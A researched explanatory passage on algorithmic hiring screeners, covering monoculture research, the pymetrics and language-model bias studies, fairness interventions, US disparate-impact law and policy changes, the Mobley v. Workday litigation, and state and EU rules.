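Sharing a screener can hurt employers too, even if the screener is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two employers that hire one person each, in random order. Each employer can rank the applicants using its own recruiter or software available to both. The employer that goes second hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

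For example, suppose three applicants are worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer. In one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. Suppose that a recruiter puts the best applicant first 57.1% of the time, and the software does so 59.8% of the time. These are the average values of the person each employer hires:

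| Who uses the software | First employer's hire | Second employer's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.242 | 2.242 |
| Only the first employer | 2.277 | 2.229 |
| Both | 2.236 | 2.236 |

Each of the two employers gains by using the software, whatever the other does. But when both use it, both do worse than if neither had. If the software mistakenly ranks the best applicant last, neither employer hires that person. With two recruiters, both would usually have to make separate mistakes for the best applicant to go unhired. This happens 12.7% of the time with shared software and 11.6% of the time with recruiters.

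Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this model of errors, however good the recruiters are, some more accurate software produces this result, but they do not claim that all more accurate software does. In the example, the loss disappears once the software puts the best applicant first about 60.5% of the time, so screeners that are much better than recruiters would improve hiring overall. In another standard model of errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in some cases an employer does better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

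The losses also seem to be modest. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which total quality falls by about 4%, and the percentage is that large partly because the average applicant in it is worth nothing to the employer. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a similar result, in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested employers reach. That limit allows a large loss, but the paper adds that the loss is usually much smaller.

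### One vendor, 156 employers

The pymetrics data cover about 4.2 million applications made between December 2018 and December 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used this vendor. Bommasani and colleagues first looked for adverse impact across all applications together, as pymetrics researchers had done, and found none. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

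But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and combined rates can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for each of two positions. The first position accepts 60% of A and 40% of B, and the second accepts 50% of A and 60% of B. The combined rates are 55% and 50%, a ratio of 0.91, although the ratio for the first position is only 0.67.

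When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact that the totals had concealed:

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

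The last column is higher partly because a difference is more likely to be statistically significant in a position with many applicants. Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter test than usual, since checking hundreds of positions will turn up some differences by chance. With the ordinary test, the figure for Black applicants rises from 10.6% of positions to 17.6%. If these positions had recommended everyone at the rate of their most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

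These results exclude the roughly 60% of applicants who didn't report their race. They also don't show whether the models were inferring anything from group membership, because the groups may have played the games differently for other reasons. Since all the data come from one vendor, they can't show whether adverse impact would have been less common if the employers had used different vendors.

The same data contain many systemic rejections. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the rate expected from independent decisions using each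 position's own rejection rate, and the actual rate was higher for every number of applications.

Few of these people were scored twice by the same model, since only 42 models served more than one company and very few applicants applied to two companies that shared one. But pymetrics kept each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so different models often scored the same performance. A second model therefore added less information than a second test would have, and someone who was ill or distracted when they played the games could lose points with every client for almost a year.

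Alternatively, the models may have agreed because some applicants were less suitable. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with the Fortune 500 audit, treating fictitious applications with the same name and other experimental traits as one person. Rejections in the audit closely matched what independent decisions would produce, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralized screening. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little to agree on. Real applicants differ in ability, so even unrelated employers would reject some of the same people.

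Bommasani and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They scored 939 applicants with 495 models, and even the least successful applicant would have passed 52 of them. But an applicant would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Passing a screener also only gets the application to a human recruiter.

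### Ten language models, one vacancy

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested whether employers who use language models from different developers are making separate judgments. Its simulated market used ten models from ten developers, including Google, Alibaba, IBM and Mistral. The researchers used realistic data on job vacancies and careers to invent 760 pairs of applicants across 76 occupations. In each pair, one applicant's name indicated race and gender, and the same applicant's graduation year indicated an age of 22–35 or 45–58. For each version of a pair, each model chose 20 times whom to interview.

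Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked them less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. If all ten models were identical and always had a preference, 50% would be, since one applicant in each pair has to lose. Compared with these benchmarks, the post-trained models agreed a good deal but were far from identical. The measure is also milder than its name suggests, because an excluded applicant lost to the same rival for the same vacancy according to nearly every model, whereas a real job-seeker faces different rivals at different employers.

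Most of the increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications. After post-training, the correlation between two models' choices, averaged over the demographic versions of each applicant, rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. How well applicants' job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models' choices. Demographic traits explained less than 2% in both. Part of the change may occur because base models often choose almost at random, as Wang, Shen and Thaler also found.

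More agreement between models isn't necessarily bad, because competent recruiters comparing the same two applicants would often agree too. But the applicants were invented, so nobody can check whether the models picked the better worker. The models could all have given too much weight to the same job titles.

Age explains most of the difference between groups. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones. Post-training made the treatment of older applicants worse in eight of the ten models. Olmo's developer released versions from several stages of training, and the penalty for older applicants roughly doubled, from 5 percentage points to 10, at the stage when the model learned from example answers. Qualifications also began to matter much more at that stage, so the same training may have caused both changes. The race and gender effects were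 smaller, and the post-trained models tended to favor Black and female applicants.

Kline and colleagues found an average penalty of 0.6 percentage points for applicants over 40. In the post-trained language models, the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the two studies covered different jobs and choosing between two people will produce larger gaps than deciding whether to contact one. Still, if one of these models marks down an older applicant, another employer's model is likely to do the same. An audit of a single model could detect the penalty but couldn't show how widespread it is.

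Post-training increased inequality between groups by one measure and reduced it by another. Among the eight combinations of race, gender and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with post-trained ones. The difference between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the highest to the lowest fell from nearly three to less than two.

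The overall exclusion rate is even less certain. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, the groups' exclusion rates were under 1% with base models and between 47% and 55% with post-trained ones. Older applicants again did worse, so that pattern is more reliable than the 17.3% figure. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they were given only a few lines about each applicant. Larger models given full résumés might agree more or less than these did.

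### The critics' case

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden argue that people worry too much about monoculture, although Raghavan helped to show that it can lower the quality of hiring. Their main point is that monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether or not employers share a ranking. When one employer hires the person at the top of a shared list, the next employer hires the runner-up. The calculation with ten copies of one decision instead assumes that every employer keeps the same cutoff, even if that leaves jobs unfilled.

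This is a good answer to the claim that shared screeners must cause mass unemployment, but it doesn't settle who will be unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture could make things better or worse for a disadvantaged group, depending on the details. Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants come from group B, both groups are equally able, and each of ten employers has nine jobs. Eight employers ignore group, while two rank everyone from B last. If those two hire first, about 12% of B is left without a job. If they hire last, the figure is 28%, because the other employers have already hired most of the applicants from A and the last two pass over everyone left from B. If all ten share a screener, 10% of B is left without a job when it ignores group and 50% when it ranks B last.

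The design of a shared screener therefore matters much more. It could remove the prejudice of the two bad employers or spread it to the other eight. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may also be easier to find and fix in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many, and there would be a single vendor to sue. But the evidence from language models suggests that shared penalties can arise without anyone intending them, so someone would have to look for them before anyone could fix them or sue.

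Monoculture might also leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because any decent screener will update its ranking when people gain experience or credentials. That is less reassuring for someone who can't get a first job. Bommasani and colleagues cite research suggesting that long unemployment itself makes interviews less likely, so a screener's early mistake could become part of the applicant's record.

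Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In their simulations, employers who made independent estimates of each applicant hired better people than employers who shared a single estimate of the same quality. A shared ranking that averaged all the employers' estimates did best, because it used all their information. So a vendor that pooled different kinds of evidence could assess applicants more fairly than any employer could alone. But Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether collecting all that evidence is practical. In real markets, employers' errors are also likely to overlap, which reduces the advantage of separate screeners.

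Hedden and Raghavan find the strongest objection to be about exploration, the problem that can leave a group permanently underestimated. If one employer gets a bad first impression of a group, others may hire its members and find that they are good. A shared screener gives every employer the same bad impression. In simulations where employers always hired whoever looked best, they found that separate screeners again did better than a shared one of the same quality, although pooling all the initial evidence did better still. The simulation assumes that every employer learns how every other employer's hires performed. Real employers usually keep such records to themselves, so they would learn more slowly.

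### Pay and employment

Neither the pymetrics data nor the language-model experiment shows how monoculture affects wages or employment. The pymetrics data include the screener's recommendation, but not whether the employer followed it, whether the applicant found work elsewhere, or what the job paid. About 84% of the applicants applied for only one position that used pymetrics, and most of them probably also applied to employers that didn't use it. The language-model experiment didn't involve employers, jobs or wages.

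In theory, pay could become more unequal even if the number of people employed stayed the same. Hedden and Raghavan describe a model by Peng and Garg in which employers with a shared ranking all make offers to the same people. Everyone who gets a job then gets one at their favorite employer, and Hedden and Raghavan add that competing offers might let these people bargain for higher pay. Members of a group that the shared screener marks down would have fewer offers to bargain with. In Becker's model, their pay depends on the least prejudiced employers with room to hire them, and a shared screener could leave them with no employer that values them more than the others do.

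Researchers could test this by linking a vendor's records to data on earnings and unemployment. At pymetrics, an applicant who scored 0.49 was nearly identical to one who scored 0.51, but only the second got a recommendation. Researchers could compare how long such people took to find work and what they earned, both where one employer used the model and where several did. If narrowly missing the cutoff hurt applicants much more where several employers used the model, that would be good evidence that sharing a screener had made it harder to find work elsewhere.

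## Blinding, constraints and the law

An employer that doesn't want its screener to evaluate people by group can change the model's inputs, its training, or the rule for selecting applicants. These measures block different inferences and have different drawbacks, and US law treats some of them as discrimination.

### Four measures on one example

Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for 100 jobs. They all take a work sample, which 60% of A and 20% of B pass. Productivity averages 70 in A and 60 in B among people who pass, and 50 in A and 40 in B among people who fail. Nothing else in the application explains the 10-point difference. The employer also knows where applicants live. A quarter of A and three-quarters of B live in the north, but location itself has no effect on productivity.

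A screener that has access to group membership and predicts as accurately as possible hires 100 of the 120 members of A who passed, and nobody from B. The table compares this default with four alternatives. The last column shows how much each alternative adds to the average squared error of the predictions.

| Measure | Hired from A | Hired from B | Average productivity of hires | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
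| Default | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Delete the group variable | 90 | 10 | 69 | 16 |
| Train with group, then average it out | 75 | 25 | 67.5 | 25 |
| Require equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 63 | 0 |
| Reward exploration (first round) | 90 | 10 | 69 | 0 |

Deleting the group variable stops the model from using group directly, but location then serves as a proxy. Among the people who passed, 90% of those in the south belong to group A, compared with half of those in the north. The model therefore predicts 69 for the southerners and 65 for the northerners, and selects the 100 southerners for hire.

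In 2011, the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a way to remove proxies. The model's builders include group during training, so the model attributes the 10-point difference to group and gives location no weight. When scoring applicants, they give everyone the same average value for group. The model then predicts 65 for anyone who passed and 45 for anyone who failed, and the jobs go to a random 100 of the 160 people who passed.

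This method keeps the information in a variable that is unrelated to group, such as any effect of long commutes from the north. Deleting location would lose this information. It would also leave the model counting a pass as worth about 24 points instead of 20, because people who pass are more likely to belong to A.

Pope and Sydnor's method requires group labels for the people in the training data, but many applicants don't report their race. Employers also can't apply it to a language model that they merely prompt. And it doesn't equalize results. In the example, B's selection rate is still a third of A's, because fewer of B's members passed.

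Both blinding and averaging out can also block inferences that would help a disadvantaged group. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) consider a college whose applicants need letters from teachers, some of whom are racially biased. Only a model that uses race can detect that students from one group get better grades than their letters suggest and raise its predictions for them.

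Requiring equal selection rates changes who gets the jobs without changing the predictions. The employer hires all 40 members of B who passed and 10 who failed. Those last 10 account for almost half the loss in productivity, because they replace members of A who average 30 points more. To meet only the four-fifths guideline, the employer would hire 55 people from A and 45 from B, and the 100 hires would average 64.5. A constraint on selection rates offsets every difference between the groups, including the difference in pass rates, for which Aigner and Cain would not blame the employer. It can also weaken the incentive to train, as Coate and Loury showed for quotas.

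Rewarding exploration corrects only false inferences. Suppose the employer has hired few people from B, and the screener gets a bonus for uncertainty until the employer has hired ten people from B who passed. If they average about 60, the screener goes back to hiring only from A. If they average about 70, it corrects its low estimate and starts treating everyone who passed alike. The experiment lowers average productivity by 1 point in the first case and has no effect on it in the second.

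All these losses are calculated assuming that the employer's records measure productivity correctly. If the 10-point difference exists only because managers underrate members of B, averaging out group loses nothing, and equal selection rates lower the true average from 70 to 68 instead of 63. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes this argument about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The program's developers tested it against rearrests, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so a constraint that makes it worse at predicting rearrest might make it better at predicting crime. This is plausible but hard to verify because, as the article acknowledges, there are reliable data on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Employers can check their records more easily, since they can at least give some workers a more objective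 test.

### When only some employers comply

Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulated a market of 50 employers, some of which adopt a constraint while the rest hire the highest scorers. A quarter of applicants belong to group B, whose scores average 0.3 standard deviations lower than group A's. When no employer complies, B's hiring rate is about 75% of A's.

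In one version, compliant employers take a quarter of their hires from B, matching its share of the population. If applicants choose employers at random, each additional compliant employer narrows the gap by the same amount. But if applicants learn where people from their group do best and apply there, the first 80% of employers to comply close only about half the gap, and the last 20% close the rest. When B makes up half the population, the first 80% don't narrow the gap at all.

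This happens because members of B move toward the compliant employers, which fill at most a quarter of their jobs from B however many apply. The other employers then get fewer applications from B and hire fewer of its members. If everyone from B applied only to the compliant 80%, B would get just 20% of all jobs.

In another version, each compliant employer hires from B in proportion to B's share of its own applicants, so B can make up far more than a quarter of its staff. The market then reaches equal hiring rates once about 30% of employers comply. But it becomes segregated, because B's members apply almost exclusively to compliant employers and the others hire none of them. Dai and colleagues note that pymetrics used this kind of applicant-based constraint.

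These dynamics can mislead an auditor who looks at one employer at a time. In the version with fixed shares, compliant and noncompliant employers accept similar fractions of their applicants from each group, so they look equally fair. The four-fifths guideline has the same weakness because it compares selection rates among people who applied.

Dai and colleagues don't intend the simulation as a realistic model of the labor market. Applicants send one application per round and wages play no role, so the 80% figure isn't a forecast. The simulation does suggest a possible advantage of monoculture, since a vendor that builds a constraint into its screener can apply that constraint to all its clients at once.

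### How the law divides things up

Economists distinguish discrimination based on dislike, false belief and accurate inference, but US employment law mostly does not. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and it is generally illegal even if the employer's belief about the group is true.

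The Supreme Court established this for accurate beliefs in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the average difference but ruled the policy illegal because the law protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man. By the same reasoning, the default screener in the example would be illegal if the groups were races or sexes, even though its predictions are the most accurate available.

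Disparate impact covers neutral rules with unequal results. It comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Supreme Court ruled against the company although lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

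The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that disparate-impact cases now follow. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

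In the example, the screener that uses location but not group hires 45% of A and 5% of B, a clear disparity. The employer could say that location is job-related because it improves predictions. A worker could propose using only the work sample, but the average productivity of hires would fall from 69 to 67.5, so on a strict reading this alternative isn't equally effective. But those 1.5 points come entirely from using location as a proxy for group, so the employer could end up defending an inference that *Manhart* forbids it to make openly. A worker could expose this by showing that location has no predictive value once the model includes group, but would need the data.

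Real employers may face less of a trade-off. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes legal scholars and computer scientists who say a prediction problem almost always has several models with equivalent accuracy. If one of them has a smaller disparity, the law could require an employer to use it.

### When a correction is unequal treatment

An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination based on race. The city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact, and it did not have one.

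The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. Equal selection rates are therefore the riskiest of the four measures. In the example, the employer could equalize the rates only by rejecting people from A who passed and hiring people from B who failed. An exploration bonus is also risky if the model counts race among the features that make an applicant unusual, as Li and colleagues' main model did. A bonus for rare colleges or career paths would be easier to defend.

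Deleting the group variable is the safest choice under disparate treatment law, though it does the least about proxies. Pope and Sydnor's method is harder to classify because it uses race during training but always gives the same score to two applicants who differ only in race. Kleinberg and colleagues say the law isn't entirely clear on whether an algorithm may use race to correct biased data. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, considers even a race-neutral action to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer using Pope and Sydnor's method could answer that its purpose is to keep race from influencing the score, whatever balance results.

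### Federal policy since April 2025

Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 not to enforce disparate-impact rules. In an opinion dated June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the 1978 rules that contain the four-fifths guideline, are unconstitutional. The office argues that the rules punish unequal results without regard to likely intent and push employers toward decisions based on race.

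The opinion interprets each of the three steps in the employer's favor. Workers must prove that the practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity. The employer only has to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the opinion presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Workers must then prove with specific evidence that an equally effective alternative exists. A screener that predicts anything the employer reasonably cares about would probably pass.

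In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), defends the older approach. She argues that the legal test for any screening device should be whether it measures what the job requires. The two approaches differ most for screeners trained on managers' past decisions, because these screeners may serve an employer's purpose without measuring ability to do the job.

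The EEOC is also withdrawing its own rules and guidance:

- It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on July 6, 2026, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm.
- It voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
- It plans to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines. National Law Review reports a projected final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

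The statute remains in force. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that disparate-impact liability will survive the guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide federal agencies but don't bind courts, and workers can still sue. The main practical change is that they can expect less federal help.

### The Workday case

The most important private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and received no offers. He and other applicants allege that its AI tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. One tool compares the skills in a résumé with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

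The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim against Workday. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that whether Workday's system has a disparate impact is a question common to the applicants, even if employers give its recommendations different weight. The group could be very large. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) cites Workday's own figure of 1.1 billion applications rejected through its software during the relevant period.

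Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a July ruling that denied Workday an immediate appeal.

On June 22, 2026, Lin also let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed, even for people who live and apply for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California and can be directly liable for what it does on employers' behalf. If so, applicants screened by a shared tool would have a single vendor to sue, as Hedden and Raghavan expect.

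In the same ruling, Lin allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the software can reject people because of signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if that is true, it doesn't rebut a disparate-impact claim. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

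No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10. One opposes nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, and the other asks Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

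### State, city and European rules

Some states are adding rules as the federal government withdraws. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The zip code rule would remove the location variable from the example, but not the many weaker proxies in a résumé.

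New York City's Local Law 144 requires automated hiring tools to undergo an independent bias audit each year that compares selection rates or scores by sex and race. Employers must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups. Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and notes that a state comptroller's audit criticized the city's enforcement in December 2025.

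The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Developers must document how these systems work, check their training data for bias and provide for human oversight. They may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which Pope and Sydnor's method requires, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

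### Is discrimination by software easier to detect?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to detect in software than in a recruiter's decisions. A recruiter accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why they rejected someone. With software, an investigator can change one feature of an application and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also examine which outcome the builders trained the model to predict, which variables they gave it and whose records they used, all without understanding the code. If recruiters sometimes overrule the software, records can show exactly when.

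This makes it possible to trace a disparity to its cause. In the example, an investigator with the data could show that location matters only as a proxy. If the disparity instead came from managers' biased ratings, the investigator could question the choice of training target. Any remaining disparity might reflect differences that arose before anyone applied, such as unequal schooling.

Kleinberg and colleagues say the argument holds only if developers store all the algorithm's components, including the training data, and make them available for examination and experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

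The Workday case shows how far US practice is from meeting this condition. In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. They recommend that other companies have lawyers direct their bias testing too. The judge also found that Workday couldn't be made to produce its customers' applicant data because it didn't control that data. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

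In November, Workday pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it. Without that information, the plaintiffs may be unable to prove age discrimination even if the tools do discriminate.

The plaintiffs did win access to demographic reports on Workday's own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. Future plaintiffs may not have such reports. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes an EEOC plan to stop requiring them from tens of thousands of private employers.

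The EU's AI Act comes closer to meeting the condition, because it gives regulators access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data. But if the system is a prompted language model, its training data may not show why it rates one applicant above another. Investigators would still have to rely largely on changing applications and comparing the model's answers, which requires access to the exact model and instructions the employer used.
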